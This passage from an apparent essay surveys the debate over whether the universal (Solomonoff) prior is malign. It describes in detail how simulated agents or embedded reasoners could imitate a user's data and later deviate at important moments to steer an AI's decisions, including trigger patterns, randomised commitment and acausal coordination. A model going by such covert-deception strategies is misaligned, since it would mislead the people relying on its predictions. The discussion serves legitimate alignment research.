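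The agents don't have to compute the data as fast as they send them. Xu points out that they could simulate the Earth slowly, store the predictions and later broadcast them through a fast output channel. If physics prevents them from controlling a particular channel that quickly, they can look for the simplest one they do control. Mikulik adds that a program can read its universe at any interval that has a short description, which would give the agents as much time as they need between bits.

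The simulators can also reuse their hardware. In his comment on Predictoria and Adversaria, Wei Dai suggested that the simulators in Adversaria could stop each copy of Predictoria some time after interfering with it, then use the freed resources to run a new copy based on an unaltered version. A fixed amount of hardware could then cover a long series of decisions, and the copies' combined weight would not fall as the real Predictoria made more observations. His trillion parallel reconstructions would still take a great deal of hardware. Wyeth lists a "pretty large amount of accessible compute" among the obstacles to the argument.

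Another commenter on Wyeth's post asked whether the agents might live in the future of the user's own universe, which would make most of this work unnecessary. The data would already exist as historical records, so the agents could copy them without simulating anything, and they would know from their own history which predictions had been important. The program would be the user's own physics with the output read from a later point, so the description length of the laws would cancel exactly. This possibility suggests that a daemon doesn't always have to recompute the data, though it does have to wait until someone who wants to misuse the records has them.

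### Reasoners written into the program

A program could also contain a daemon without simulating a universe. Mikulik begins with a program that contains a reasoner directly, and only later turns to evolved civilisations as a more concrete version of the same argument. Such a reasoner can use all of the machine's time and memory, so it can run an Ackermann-sized search. It also has no difficulty with output channels, because the program can print whatever the reasoner chooses.

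In return, the program has to specify the reasoner and its goals, which evolution would otherwise supply. Mikulik argues that when the intended model of a string takes a very large number of bits, there can be a shorter program in which a reasoner with simple goals decides to print that string. His reason is that the space of programs seems too vast to contain no such case. He gives no example and doesn't estimate the length of either program.

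A commenter on his post objected that if predicting a string is commonly useful, there should be a simple reason, and that reason should provide a way to compute the string without any agent that decides whether to predict it correctly. The objection is weak against evolved agents, because the robot's camera in Christiano's example is important without being simple. It is much stronger against a reasoner written into the program. That program already includes a method for finding important users and reading their data, so deleting the part that decides when to deceive them would leave a shorter program that predicts equally well. Nobody can shorten an evolved daemon this way, because its code describes only physics and a channel.

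Wyeth's objection that a program could use hard-coded intelligence to find the user directly supports the same conclusion. The daemons that gain most from unlimited machine time are therefore also the easiest to beat with a shorter program. Mikulik, however, expects directly specified reasoners to cause some distortion even if civilisations don't try to influence the prior. He doubts they would bother, since hardly anyone uses it.

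### The price of waiting

Agents take time to evolve, so a program that waits for them has to specify when to start reading. Specifying step t takes about K(t) bits, where K(t) is the Kolmogorov complexity of t. Eric Langlois, commenting on Mikulik's post, at first saw this as a serious obstacle. He wrote that specifying a starting time late enough for life to arise and reason about the universal prior would take a huge number of bits.

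This is true of most large numbers but not of round ones. In the invented language with 4-bit symbols, `2^2^100` takes seven symbols, or 28 bits, although the number it stands for has about 4 × 10^29 digits. A typical number of that size takes about 2^100 bits, or 10^30, because there are 2^(2^100) smaller numbers to tell apart and fewer than 2^n programs are shorter than n bits. Xu mentions a way to specify even longer waits in few bits, using the busy beaver numbers. For programs of n bits, the busy beaver number is the longest time any of them runs before halting. A daemon can include the program that runs for that long and start reading when it halts. This takes about n bits, and as n grows, the wait eventually exceeds the value of any computable function of n, including the Ackermann function.

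The agents must also exist at the chosen moment. If a civilisation arises at step T and lasts until step 2T, some power of two falls within its lifetime. For T around 10^60, the pointer can be `2^200`, which takes 20 bits. For a typical T near 2^(2^100), the exponent has 31 digits and the pointer takes 132 bits, unless the civilisation survives until a step whose number is shorter to write. This helps to explain Demski's objection to very late pointers. Wyeth adds that simple ways around the objection seem to require a hard-coded description of intelligence. For example, a program that starts reading "when intelligent life appears" needs no date, but it has to define intelligent life.

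Langlois's own answer is the trigger mentioned earlier, a short sequence at one place in the universe that is unlikely to occur naturally, which requires neither a date nor a definition. If the place behaves like a series of coin tosses, a given pattern of n bits turns up about once every 2^n steps, so the program needs a pattern of at least 200 bits to stay silent for 10^60 steps. An arbitrary pattern of that length would take 200 bits to specify, as many as an arbitrary starting time, but a pattern with a simple rule takes far fewer. For example, the numbers from 1 to 100, written one after another in binary, form a 580-bit string that would occur by chance about once in 10^175 steps, yet the rule for it is very short. A long row of ones would be a bad choice, because in the Game of Life a small block of live cells can persist forever. Christiano gives physical examples in his exchange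 with Cohen, such as a high-energy experiment that puts matter into a state that has never occurred before.

Cohen objected that most simple programs containing life would start printing long before life appeared, and that making them wait would require a "cumbersome description" of how to recognise it. But a program with a trigger only has to recognise a pattern.

The intended model also has to specify a starting time, and this may well take more bits than specifying the daemon's. The universe is about 4 × 10^20 milliseconds old, so picking out a millisecond with nothing special about it takes about 69 bits. The people who switched on the camera didn't choose a round number of steps since the beginning of the universe, but agents who understand their own physics can, which makes their starting time shorter to describe.

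The daemon's other pointer, to the moment of interference, also becomes harder to keep short. Wyeth describes the important moments as those with short descriptions. Fewer than 2^(n+1) moments have a description of at most n bits, so important moments must become rarer over time, and a user who keeps seeing them pass without interference should eventually learn that nobody is going to interfere. Wyeth considers this fairly clear-cut but not a full answer to Christiano. The complexity of the current moment grows very slowly, so the possibility of interference could affect the user's predictions for many years, especially around important decisions.

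## The reply that simulated agents limit their own computation

Agents with enough computing power for all this may still prefer to use it for something else. The pseudonymous writer X4vier raised this objection in 2018, in a post that LessWrong lists among the variations on Christiano's argument. X4vier wrote that the universal prior has no explicit penalty for computation, but that the agents inside a program face an implicit one. If predicting a user's next observation takes a lot of computing, the agents have to divert it from other things they care about. X4vier offered this as one of "a few weak reasons" for doubt, and thought that together they might reduce the daemons' weight to a reasonable level without eliminating them.

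In his restatement from the same year, Mikulik similarly wrote that reasoners that evolve inside a simulated universe have "implicit runtime bounds" because they probably care about more than the prior. He added that the range of possible reasoners is still vast and includes superintelligences with strange goals.

### When an attempt is worth its cost

A simple model shows what the objection can achieve. Let V be what the agents would gain, by their own values, from full control of the predictions they want to influence. Let p be the chance that an attempt gives them this control, and C the value of whatever else they could have done with the resources. They make the attempt if

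p × V > C

The chance p accounts for everything that could go wrong. Nobody might act on the prior, the message might never reach the output, or rivals might take the gain. The cost C covers the search for users, the study of the agents' own physics and the machinery for sending the message. X4vier gives the example that the agents could instead use the resources to simulate happy copies of themselves.

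The burden may also fall on people who don't share the goal. Cohen imagined a world in which one inhabitant in a thousand cares about the universal prior. He thought the output would most likely depend on the most complex features of their society, and that the other 999 would also care about those features and wouldn't let a few enthusiasts rearrange them. Christiano expects much less burdensome methods to be available.

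None of these quantities appears in the daemon's description length. They affect the daemons' weight only by determining which civilisations take part. If a share f of civilisations takes part, counted by the weight of their programs, the daemons' combined weight is f times what it would be with full participation, a loss of −log₂ f bits.

In the earlier made-up example, the intended model took 200 bits and the daemon 185, on the assumption that one civilisation in a thousand took part. Other shares give these results:

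| Share taking part | Loss | Daemon's total | Weight relative to the intended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 10 bits | 185 bits | 33,000 times |
| One in a million | 20 bits | 195 bits | 32 times |
| One in a billion | 30 bits | 205 bits | 1/32 |
| One in a trillion | 40 bits | 215 bits | 1/33,000 |

The two programs have equal weight when about one civilisation in 33 million takes part. These daemons would therefore still have more weight even if 999,999 civilisations in a million refused.

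Cohen allowed 15 bits for the agents' decision to imitate important strings and 5 bits for their decision to deviate later, which together come to a share of about one in a million. Christiano found this share surprisingly low but "not totally indefensible", and said it depended on how many resources the influence requires.

Cohen's 5 bits come from a different motive, survival. Some civilisations might believe that a user is running them and will stop as soon as their output contains an error. They would then try to predict correctly forever, which would make them harmless to the user. Cohen guessed that 31 out of 32 civilisations that try to influence their output do so to survive. But their belief that a user is running them is doubtful on Christiano's picture, in which nobody runs these programs and a user only reasons about them.

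### Why refusal is not a running-time penalty

A computational penalty would depend on how long a program runs, unlike the agents' refusal to take part. If the penalty divides a program's weight by its number of steps, a program that runs for 10^60 steps loses about 199 bits, one that runs for 10^120 steps loses about 399, and each further doubling removes another bit. If one civilisation in a million takes part, daemons lose 20 bits however long the program runs. The machine may spend most of its steps on empty space or on the ages before life appears, but those steps use none of the agents' resources, so the agents have no reason to reduce them. Refusal also reduces only the daemons' weight, whereas the penalty would reduce the intended model's weight too.

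The share that takes part depends on how many resources the agents must use. Suppose that each doubling of the resources required halves the share willing to take part. Each doubling then reduces the daemons' weight by one bit, just as it would under the penalty. But the decline stops at agents who value only influence through the prior. For them C is zero, because no other use of the resources is worth anything, and any positive chance of success is enough. If such agents control one civilisation in a billion, refusal can reduce the daemons' weight by at most 30 bits.

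The physics of their universe still limits what these agents can compute, but a reasoner written directly into a program can have the same single goal without even that limit.

Agents with ordinary values may also take part if they have enough computation. Christiano argued that it probably doesn't matter whether small universes can simulate the user, as long as very big universes can and some of their inhabitants care about small ones. He suggested measuring size against the largest 1 per cent of universes in the prior. Restricting the daemons to that 1 per cent lowers their prior weight by 6.6 bits. In a universe that allowed 10^250 operations, the generous figure from the earlier estimate, a project of 10^200 operations would use one part in 10^50 of the total.

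### Spreading the cost over many users

Christiano's first answer to X4vier was that the necessary computations aren't very expensive in total. The agents can run them once and then broadcast the result on many output channels. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* adds that the cost of working out how other universes use the prior is roughly fixed, while there are many such universes to influence. If the research costs F, and each of n users offers a gain v with probability p, the agents should act when

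n × p × v > F

Suppose the agents value the resources their research uses as much as a billion successful manipulations, and each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success. The research is then worthwhile if they can target more than 10^12 users. The agents may well expect more users than that because the universal prior covers every computable universe, but the gains add up only if the agents care about what happens in all of those universes.

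X4vier was not convinced, because the agents have to search other universes for users as well as continue one sequence of bits. They may also have to simulate their own universe to learn which output channels are plausible. That simulation could be difficult, because the present state of a universe usually doesn't reveal its age or initial state. In the Game of Life, for example, a pattern that moves away at the maximum speed carries information that nobody behind it can ever recover.

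Christiano admitted that the question was "a little bit complicated" and that his original post had not argued for his view of it. He also withdrew part of his first answer, saying it had wrongly focused on the work of producing predictions in real time. He still thought that the agents' job was easy enough. To understand their own program, they need to find a simple model of their physics, which may be too hard in some universes. But if it is too hard in 90 per cent of them, the daemons lose only 3.3 bits. He noted that a critic would need "a lot of different 90%'s". Five independent obstacles of this size would remove 16.6 bits, enough to cancel the 15-bit lead that daemons have, on the made-up figures above, when one civilisation in a thousand takes part.

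He was less certain about predictors that also take inputs, such as the user's actions, presumably because the agents can't finish their calculation in advance if the correct output depends on what the user does in the meantime. Christiano thought the answer probably still worked.

The agents can also save resources by choosing a channel that is easier to control. X4vier pointed out that the simplest channels may take the most resources to control. One can build a working copy of the computer game Minecraft inside Minecraft, but the copy can't run as fast as the original. Similarly, agents in the Game of Life could compute any sequence of bits but might be unable to make one cell display a new bit at every step. The agents would have to weigh the simplicity of a channel against the resources needed to control it.

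How much simplicity daemons can give up depends on their lead. In the example with a 15-bit lead, they have 99.997 per cent of the combined weight of the two programs. If they choose a channel that takes 10 more bits to specify, they keep 97 per cent. They may therefore be able to save a lot of computation and keep almost all their control. Without a lead, the same choice would reduce their weight to about a thousandth of the intended model's.

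### Acting one time in a hundred

In his later exchange with Cohen, Christiano proposed another way to reduce the resources needed. A civilisation could choose at random, making the attempt with a probability of 1 per cent and otherwise devoting itself entirely to other things. This divides the expected resource use by 100 and lowers the daemons' weight by only about 7 bits. Christiano doubted that agents would want to give up even those 7 bits, but he used the example to show how few resources an attempt could take.

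Cohen objected that rational agents don't behave like this. If a pair of shoes costs $100, which is more than he is willing to pay, he could buy them with a probability of 1 per cent. His expected spending would fall to $1, but he would get the shoes only one time in a hundred. Randomising reduces the cost and the benefit together, so a purchase that wasn't worthwhile before still isn't. More generally, he didn't see how randomising between two policies could produce more value than the better one.

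Christiano replied that influence, unlike a pair of shoes, doesn't fall in proportion to the probability of acting. If daemons are far ahead, halving their weight barely changes the prediction. Let R be the ratio of the daemons' weight to the intended model's if the agents were certain to act, and let a be the probability that they do. Their share of the combined weight is then

control = aR / (1 + aR)

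Suppose that R is 1,000 and that the attempt costs ten times as much as full control is worth. If the agents value control in proportion to this share, the choice looks as follows, with full control worth 1:

| Probability of acting | Control | Expected cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.9% | 10 | −9.0 |
| 10% | 99.0% | 1 | −0.01 |
| 1% | 90.9% | 0.1 | 0.81 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.49 |

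Acting for certain would bring the agents a large net loss, but acting with a probability of 1 per cent brings a net gain and is close to the best choice here, about 0.9 per cent. If the cost rises to 250 times the value of full control, the best probability is 0.1 per cent and the agents get half the control. They stop acting altogether only when the cost reaches 1,000 times that value. A 10-bit lead thus lets them tolerate costs far above what the simple rule p × V > C would allow.

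Cohen's reasoning is correct for weak daemons. If R is a thousandth, full commitment gives the agents about 0.1 per cent control, and a 1 per cent chance of acting gives them about 0.001 per cent. Their control then falls in proportion to the resources they expect to use. The 1 per cent strategy is therefore evidence that daemons with a large lead would be hard to deter by making the attempt use more resources, but it can't establish that daemons have a large weight in the first place.

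The strategy also requires the user's beliefs to respond to the agents' policy. A civilisation that must act after throwing its dice has to do all the computation, whatever the average over all possible throws. Christiano therefore supposes that the agents commit early enough, or behave predictably enough, for a user who reasons about them to take the policy into account. He says the project fails if the agents can't affect the user's beliefs. In the arrangement he considers most robust, a user simulates the early history of some civilisations to check whether they make such commitments, which gives those civilisations an ordinary causal reason to make them. He expects this question of decision theory to be the main point of disagreement for many people.

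Cohen objected more broadly to the use of chance in Christiano's story, where the agents also choose at random which output rule to act on. Someone offered either a sure 0.9 or an even chance of 0 or 1 doesn't toss a coin and then act as if the gamble were certain to yield 1. Cohen argued that each departure from reasonable behaviour might lose the agents only a few bits, but if the story requires one at every step, their rationality explains little of the result. The table shows that agents with a large lead do better by their own values when they randomise whether to act, which answers his objection for that decision but doesn't settle the dispute over output rules.

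### Competition among daemons

X4vier also argued that the reward would be "pretty measly". Many civilisations with opposing values, in universes of similar complexity, would be trying to influence the same beliefs, so each could expect only a small part of the gain. Christiano replied that this can't show that the prior is benign. If few agents try to manipulate it, each gets a lot of influence, so more have a reason to join. If so many try that the return is small, manipulation is already common. He concluded that the number of manipulators would settle at a level where they have a large majority of the weight. X4vier accepted this answer.

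A model of free entry gives the same result. Suppose every rival has as much weight as the intended model, and full control is worth 1,000 times the resources an attempt uses. With N rivals, each has 1/(N + 1) of the control. New rivals join as long as this share is worth more than the resources an attempt uses, so the number stops growing at 999. Each rival then has a thousandth of the control, which is worth exactly what it used, and together the rivals have 99.9 per cent.

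The conclusion depends on the starting weights. If each rival has only a thousandth of the intended model's weight, even the first one would gain slightly less than it gives up by trying, so nobody would join. Christiano's reply therefore rules out rivalry as a protection against strong daemons, but does not show whether the daemons are strong.

Xu also considers the argument that agents with different preferences should push any given decision equally hard in every direction, so that their efforts cancel out and agents who foresee this won't bother. He answers that weight falls exponentially with program length, so one simple universe may have most of the influence on any particular version of the prior. Agents with different values also care about different decisions, so perhaps very few civilisations have both enough weight to affect any one decision and an interest in the result.

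If the agents went ahead anyway, the prediction would still be distorted even if their influences cancelled out. Suppose the intended model assigns probability 1 to the next bit being a 1, while the 999 rivals are split almost evenly between predicting 0 and predicting 1. The user then gives a 1 a probability of about one half, which is useless as a prediction even though no rival has gained much.

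Xu also describes how a hundred equally strong civilisations with different preferences could avoid this. Each exerts influence with a probability of 1 per cent, so each gets a hundredth of the resources in expectation, which may be worthwhile if the resources are vast.

For this to work, the civilisations must draw lots separately for each decision. If each one acted in 1 per cent of its possible histories, they would all lose the same 6.6 bits and still oppose one another, because the prior adds up the weight of all those histories. A lottery based on details of the decision itself avoids this. With a hundred independent draws, no civilisation acts on about 37 per cent of decisions, exactly one acts on another 37 per cent, and two or more act on the other 26 per cent. Each civilisation therefore has sole control of only about one decision in 270, so they would do better to coordinate their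 draws.

Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that civilisations would coordinate by striking bargains early in their history, and would use only enough computation to make sure that daemons as a group dominate. They might agree to use their influence for a compromise between their values. Because they can't communicate, they would have to bargain by reasoning about one another, a process known as acausal trade. Christiano acknowledges that his confidence in such coordination is a minority view.

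A commenter on X4vier's post asked whether anyone had described even a toy collection of worlds in which such trade is rational. The commenter suspected that successful trading networks might be very rare, and that far more programs might "trade" with partners who don't exist.

In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth considers the weaker possibility that even if universes like Adversaria fail to coordinate, they may have some regularities in their values that cause them to push in a common direction. Another participant argues that a user can't learn anything about the simulators' values from the bare idea of being in a simulation, because that idea is compatible with every possible observation and so predicts nothing specific.

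### The price of an exact history

The objection had the most effect on Christiano where it concerned the user's past. In his answer to X4vier, he conceded that the prior could be benign on real data if good prediction requires an exact simulation of history that takes a great deal of computation. He considered this a harder problem for the agents than the search for important users.

Instead of simulating every user's history, the agents could pick one important user at random, as in the earlier calculation, and reproduce only that user's past. But if their universe is about the same size as the user's, even one exact history may be too much to compute, because computers occupying only part of their universe would have to track all of the user's.

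Agents who take part but refuse to simulate exactly lose weight differently from agents who refuse to take part at all. At the earlier rate of a thousandth of a bit per observation, an approximation loses 10 bits after 10,000 observations and keeps losing. If one participating civilisation in a thousand runs an exact simulation instead, counting only those civilisations lowers the daemons' weight by 10 bits, however much data the user collects. The approximate daemons therefore have more weight at first, but the exact ones have more after 10,000 observations.

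Real data would thus eliminate the daemons that use little computation, but it would eliminate all daemons only if exact simulation were impossible or if almost nobody used the computation it requires. This is why the largest universes matter so much to Christiano. He thinks they probably make the concession irrelevant, though he agrees that the issue is complicated.

Even if the concession holds, it protects only a user who can condition the true prior on real data. Christiano pointed out that an AI system trying to reason about Solomonoff induction would be no better than the simulators at telling whether a simulation was historically exact. Only someone who can calculate what the exact history would have produced can see the small errors that would rule out an approximate daemon. A user without that ability might keep giving the daemon significant weight long after its weight under the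 true prior had become negligible.

### Whether anyone has a reason to try

The agents may have no use for the influence, however little they must give up to get it. One commenter on X4vier's post asked why civilisations with enough computing power to simulate many universes like ours would want this one. A commenter on Wyeth's post objected that the universal prior puts no penalty on computation, while Christiano's argument assumes that computation is scarce. But only the machine's computation is unlimited, so the agents could still want more of their own. If computing power is all they want, though, they may have little to gain from a universe much smaller than theirs.

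In Christiano's story, the simulated agents have a different motive. Their civilisation learns that a very small Turing machine could produce its physics. The inhabitants don't regard Turing machines as deeply meaningful, so they take this as a clue that they exist in the imagination of someone thinking about the universal prior. They suspect that this person lives in a more important universe, and they want to affect what happens there. Agents with this view might care a great deal about a universe with few resources. Christiano suggests that people would have discussed the possibility even without the clue, but he doesn't say how common the view would be.

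Mikulik mainly doubted that anyone would ever act on the true prior. If no decision depends on it, V × p is zero and even an attempt that takes very few resources is a waste. He could think of one possible exception, an AI that reasoned about the prior abstractly and was naive enough not to worry about manipulation. He also supposed that, among so many civilisations, some would mistakenly try to influence the prior. If one civilisation in a billion made this mistake, daemons would be 30 bits below full participation, under the conversion used above. Nostalgebraist's objection that the prior is uncomputable strengthens the doubt that anyone would act on it.

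The user might also deliberately remove the simulators' motive. A commenter on Wyeth's post argued that simulators will reproduce a user's observations only if they expect to gain influence. If the user firmly refuses to act on the possibility of being in their simulation, they have nothing to gain and never run it, so the user is right to disregard it. Another participant thought this misunderstood the problem. The user needs beliefs to choose any action, and those beliefs include a daemon's predictions, which nothing marks as hostile. The user would have to rely on beliefs from the same prior to decide that their own beliefs are an attempt at manipulation.

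In a 2024 comment exchange with a defender of the argument, nostalgebraist gave a different reason for restraint. The defender had suggested that everyone who uses the prior is trying to work out which program they live in. Nostalgebraist replied that the manipulators and their victims are then in the same position, because the agents inside programs also want to know where they are and don't want to be misled. If they reason alike, each can expect the others to make the same choice. If they all try to manipulate one another, each gains influence over others but loses as much to them and uses up resources in the attempt, so they would all do better to abstain.

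This argument requires symmetry between attacker and victim, because an attacker who never relies on the prior has nothing to fear from retaliation. Nostalgebraist agreed that daemons need some such difference from their victims. The defender proposed a naive victim that estimates which universes it probably lives in and acts on the estimate without asking who might have arranged it. Careful designers would avoid building such a system, so perhaps nobody would rely on the prior and there would be no reason to manipulate it. Nostalgebraist thought it equally possible that nobody would manipulate the prior and everybody would therefore rely on it, and the defender conceded the point. The defender still thought that large parts of reality might contain powerful but naive agents who would give in to the manipulators' demands.

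How many civilisations must abstain depends on how the user applies the prior. In the true prior, every civilisation that defects keeps its full weight, and on the made-up figures above, one defector in 33 million would be enough to match the intended model's weight. A user who only reasons about how civilisations behave in general would never notice a lone defector. As nostalgebraist observed, a civilisation gains nothing by defecting against such a user, and if civilisations know this, each has less reason to expect others to defect.

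## Whether agents in a computable world can anticipate a user of the prior

Agents who want to manipulate a user need to know what the user will do with a prediction. nostalgebraist's main objection in *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?* was that these agents may have no way to find out, because they live in a computable world and the universal prior is uncomputable.

### A true prior or an approximation

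Because the agents can't compute the prior, they can't simulate anyone who uses it. Nostalgebraist therefore asked what sort of universe they could be searching when they look for users, and saw two possibilities.

The user's universe might allow hypercomputation, which is computation that no Turing machine can perform. The user could then consult the true prior. The agents' program is part of the sum that defines this prior, so their output would affect the user's predictions, but they couldn't simulate the user to learn which output would serve them.

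If the user's universe is instead computable, the user would rely on an approximation of the prior, which the agents could in principle simulate. But Christiano's argument concerns the weight of programs in the true prior, and an approximation may give those programs no weight. Nostalgebraist had not seen a version of the argument that addressed this.

| The user relies on | Can the agents simulate the user? | Does the agents' output affect the user? |
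|---|---|---|
| The true universal prior | No | Yes |
| A computable approximation | In principle | Only if the approximation gives weight to their program |

The agents seem to need a yes in both columns.

### An estimate without a known error

A commenter on the post suggested that the two cases are more similar than they seem, because a single Turing machine can approximate the universal prior from below, which in a sense lets a computable user use the true prior. Nostalgebraist replied that the user would never know how close the current estimate was to the true prior.

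The four-program machine from the beginning illustrates the difficulty. The user has seen 0101, and the three programs that fit have a combined weight of 11/64. All four programs together account for 27/64 of the possible coin tosses. The other 37/64 belongs to programs that run forever without printing anything, but as far as the user can tell, any of them might print 0101 on the next step. M(0101) could therefore be anything from 11/64 to 48/64, and the probability that the next bit is a 0 could be anything from 17 to 94 per cent. Running the programs for longer doesn't narrow either range, because no general procedure can determine which programs will never print anything.

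The estimate can also be badly wrong before all the fitting programs have printed. If program 110 were very slow, the user would see only the other two, which both print a 1 next. The user would then estimate the probability of a 0 as zero, although its true probability is 73 per cent.

Another commenter proposed running all programs shorter than n bits for m steps each and increasing both numbers. This approaches the prior in the limit, but the user cannot compute when to stop, because m has to grow as fast as the busy beaver numbers to ensure that every such program that will ever print the data has done so.

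The commenter who raised approximation from below also mentioned sampling, which means feeding the machine coin tosses and recording what it prints. But to predict, the user needs samples that begin with the data already seen. If the data had a prior probability of 2^(−185), the daemon's weight in the made-up example, the user would need about 5 × 10^55 samples on average to get one match. The commenter agreed that sampling gives no usable estimate of conditional probabilities in general, but thought such approximations might still be good enough in practice.

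The agents therefore can't work out a user's predictions from the definition of the prior alone. They also have to know which programs the user has run and for how long.

### Why a simulation of oneself lags behind

Suppose that the user runs programs for long enough to include the agents' own. Nostalgebraist argued that the agents' simulation of this user would always be too late. The arrangement is as follows:

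1. A program simulates the agents' universe.
2. The agents build a computer in it and simulate the user's universe.
3. The user in that simulation runs many programs to make a prediction.
4. One of them is the program from step 1, so a second copy of the agents' universe starts running inside the first.

The second copy runs more slowly than the first because the agents' computer is only part of their universe. That computer also spends most of its time on the rest of the user's universe and on the user's other programs.

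Suppose the agents start their simulation when their universe is 10 billion years old, and the second copy runs a million times more slowly than the first. The user reads a bit from their universe when it is 20 billion years old. The agents want to watch this happen before they decide what to send, but the second copy reaches that age only when their own universe is about 2 × 10^16 years old, long after they sent the bit. Starting earlier doesn't help, because a copy that starts later and runs more slowly can never catch up. The second copy also contains a third, which runs 10^12 times more slowly than the first, and so on.

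Nostalgebraist conceded that the agents might get around this by inferring later events instead of waiting for their simulation to reach them. A user who has read a channel once will probably read it again, so the agents could guess where to send their message. Deciding what to send would be much harder, because they would have to forecast the user's world at times their simulation hadn't reached, probably over an extremely long period.

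The lag matters only if the agents need the second copy. Until the user first runs the agents' program, the user's history contains no copy of them, so they can simulate it like any other history. When the simulated user starts the program, the agents can pause the simulation and replace the program with a short one that just prints a bit. They don't need a simulation to learn what their own universe will print, because they choose it. They can try a 0 and then a 1, see how the user reacts to each, and send the one they prefer.

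This might even work against a user of the true prior. One commenter imagined a universe that is computable except for a phone app that instantly returns the next bit of any file according to the file's shortest description. The agents could simulate everything but the app's answers and fill those in themselves.

The substitution is accurate only if the agents' program determines the prediction. If daemons that send the same bit have 99.9 per cent of the weight, the substitute is within a tenth of a percentage point of the user's actual prediction. If the agents have a millionth of the weight, they have to estimate what all the other programs print, which they were trying to avoid. A user who has consulted the prior many times is also harder to simulate, because each earlier prediction may have changed what the user did next.

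### A practical user favours fast programs

Nostalgebraist's other argument is that any approximation people would actually adopt would consistently favor fast programs, rather than differ from the universal prior by random error. A user who needs an answer by a certain time has to drop every program that hasn't printed anything by then. A sensible user would also give fast programs more weight than slow ones within the time allowed, so that the programs left out for lack of time mostly have little weight.

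The agents expect a simulated user to adopt a predictor because it is useful in practice. Such a predictor gives little or no weight to programs like theirs, which have to run a whole universe, including the parts irrelevant to the output, before printing anything of interest. Nostalgebraist concluded that agents in computable universes can't reason about the universal prior well enough to use their influence over it, and have no influence over the faster predictors they can reason about.

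Another participant reached a similar result for programs in which simulated beings tamper with the output. These programs contribute exactly nothing to any approximation that humans could compute, because nobody has enough computing power to run one long enough to produce output. They would matter only to a user in a universe with far more computing power.

This is a problem for Christiano's suggestion that the largest universes could do the manipulating. To simulate the user's world in full, the agents need more computation than that world uses, but to run the agents' program, the user needs more computation than the agents' universe uses. Both can't be true, so manipulation is possible only if at least one side uses a shortcut instead of simulating the other exactly.

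A commenter who defended Christiano's argument denied that every method of induction favours fast computations, and gave theories in physics as the counterexample. Physicists accept laws whose full consequences they could never compute. A user who judged hypotheses this way could give a slow universe a high probability without running it, then reason about what its inhabitants would do, as Kosoy and Christiano suppose. The efficiency argument is therefore strong against a user who predicts only by running programs, but much weaker against one who also reasons about programs too slow to run.

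### Understanding a search without running it

Nostalgebraist saw a general difficulty underlying both arguments. Suppose you are one item in a large collection that someone is searching. To steer the search, you have to know how it treats every other item. But if you know that, the search seems unnecessary, since the searcher could discard the other items and ask you for the result. Christiano's argument requires that understanding the search well enough to control it takes less ability than running it. Nostalgebraist thought this might be true, but that nobody had shown it.

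The defender thought such gaps were very common and gave the example of a government that asks ten experts for advice. One expert can guess what makes officials trust an expert and where the other nine are weak, and can use this to gain influence without building a copy of the government and hiring copies of the experts. Another commenter objected that the other nine can do the same, so the first expert has to reason about their plans too. The defender answered that this is an ordinary game in which everyone moves at once, and that people can play such games well or badly even though they have to think about one another.

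Another commenter described a case in which nobody has to think about anyone else's mind. Several people must find the volume of a pyramid, and each gets different measurements, such as its height or the areas of its faces. Everyone knows which kinds of measurement the others have. If everyone is equally good at geometry, a good geometer can work out who can find the exact volume and who can only bound it. The commenter suggested that civilisations could reason about one another in the same way, from each one's resources and information, but called this speculative and knew of no proof.

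Agents can sometimes influence a user without knowing anything about them. One participant imagined that our universe was deterministic and had a short program, and that a rocket could reach its centre. People could leave a plaque there saying that the answer to every question is SpongeBob. Anyone who simulated this universe and looked at its centre after 10^1000 steps would read it. But a daemon must first match the user's past data.

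Agents may also find the user's reasoning easier to reproduce than the user's whole world. Another commenter pointed out that if a user predicts by a fast chain of reasoning, agents can repeat it without simulating themselves. The more accurately the user reasons about the prior, the more control this would give the agents.

### Whether small errors stay small

The defender wanted to treat the agents as if they could compute the universal prior exactly. Competent agents would approximate it as well as they could, and theorists often study an ideal case first and then correct for the most important differences from reality. For example, computer scientists measure an algorithm by its running time on the worst possible input. The result is sometimes far too pessimistic, but people who know the field learn when to adjust it.

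Nostalgebraist replied with a distinction from applied mathematics. Let ε be a small number that measures how far a real problem differs from an ideal one. In a regular perturbation problem, a small ε changes the solution only slightly. In a singular one, any ε above zero changes what kind of solution there is, however small ε becomes. Two equations show the difference:

| Equation | Solutions at ε = 0 | Solutions at ε = 0.01 |
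|---|---|---|
| x² + εx − 1 = 0 (regular) | 1 and −1 | 0.995 and −1.005 |
| εx² + x − 1 = 0 (singular) | 1 | 0.990 and −101 |

The second equation has an extra solution whenever ε is above zero, and reducing ε only moves that solution further away. Nostalgebraist's example was the thin layer of slowed air around an aircraft wing. It takes up very little space, but leaving it out of a model gives the wrong forces on the wing.

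Nostalgebraist suspected that the agents' problem is singular because it involves self-reference. If the agents have the exact prior, the prior inside their universe is the same as the one outside, and a single consistency condition is enough. If they have only an approximation, it may contain agents with a coarser approximation, whose simulations contain an even coarser one. The outcome at the top level then depends on the whole series of approximations.

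A simple model shows what is at stake. Suppose that each level adds an error of ε, and that an error at one level causes an error a times as large at the level above. The total error at the top is

ε × (1 + a + a² + a³ + …)

If a is one half, the total error never exceeds 2ε. If a is 1, an ε of one in a million adds up to an error of 1 after a million levels. If a is 2, the error reaches 1 after only 20 levels, and the prediction at the top is then useless.

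The defender's example of coarse models that work belongs to the harmless case. A chess program that uses Monte Carlo tree search evaluates a move by playing out many possible continuations. It can't calculate each side's reasoning about the other all the way to the end of the game, but it plays quite well even if it models both sides as moving at random beyond a certain depth. In the simple model, if a is one half, a completely wrong assumption ten levels down changes the result at the top by only about a thousandth.

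Nobody in the discussion estimated *a* for users of the universal prior, and it probably depends on the user. An error of one in a million will rarely matter to the agents if the user acts whenever a predicted probability exceeds 90 per cent, but it makes their simulation worthless if the user's decision depends on the twentieth digit of the prediction.

Nostalgebraist also doubted that ε could be small, since the universal prior involves running every program and one program can't do that in finite time. The defender agreed that no single machine could approximate the prior arbitrarily well, but thought the argument didn't need such a machine, because one could define a prior over a finite set of programs that all halt and still include universes with clever agents.

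A finite prior is computable, but the agents still can't run it. One example, from the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, is Solomonoff induction with cut-offs, which runs every program of N bits for T steps. This takes up to 2^N × T steps, or about 10^30 × T for 100-bit programs. Agents inside one of these programs have at most T steps for everything they do, so they can't reproduce the user's calculation. They would have to predict its result by a method that takes less computation, and how accurate that would be is again the point in dispute.

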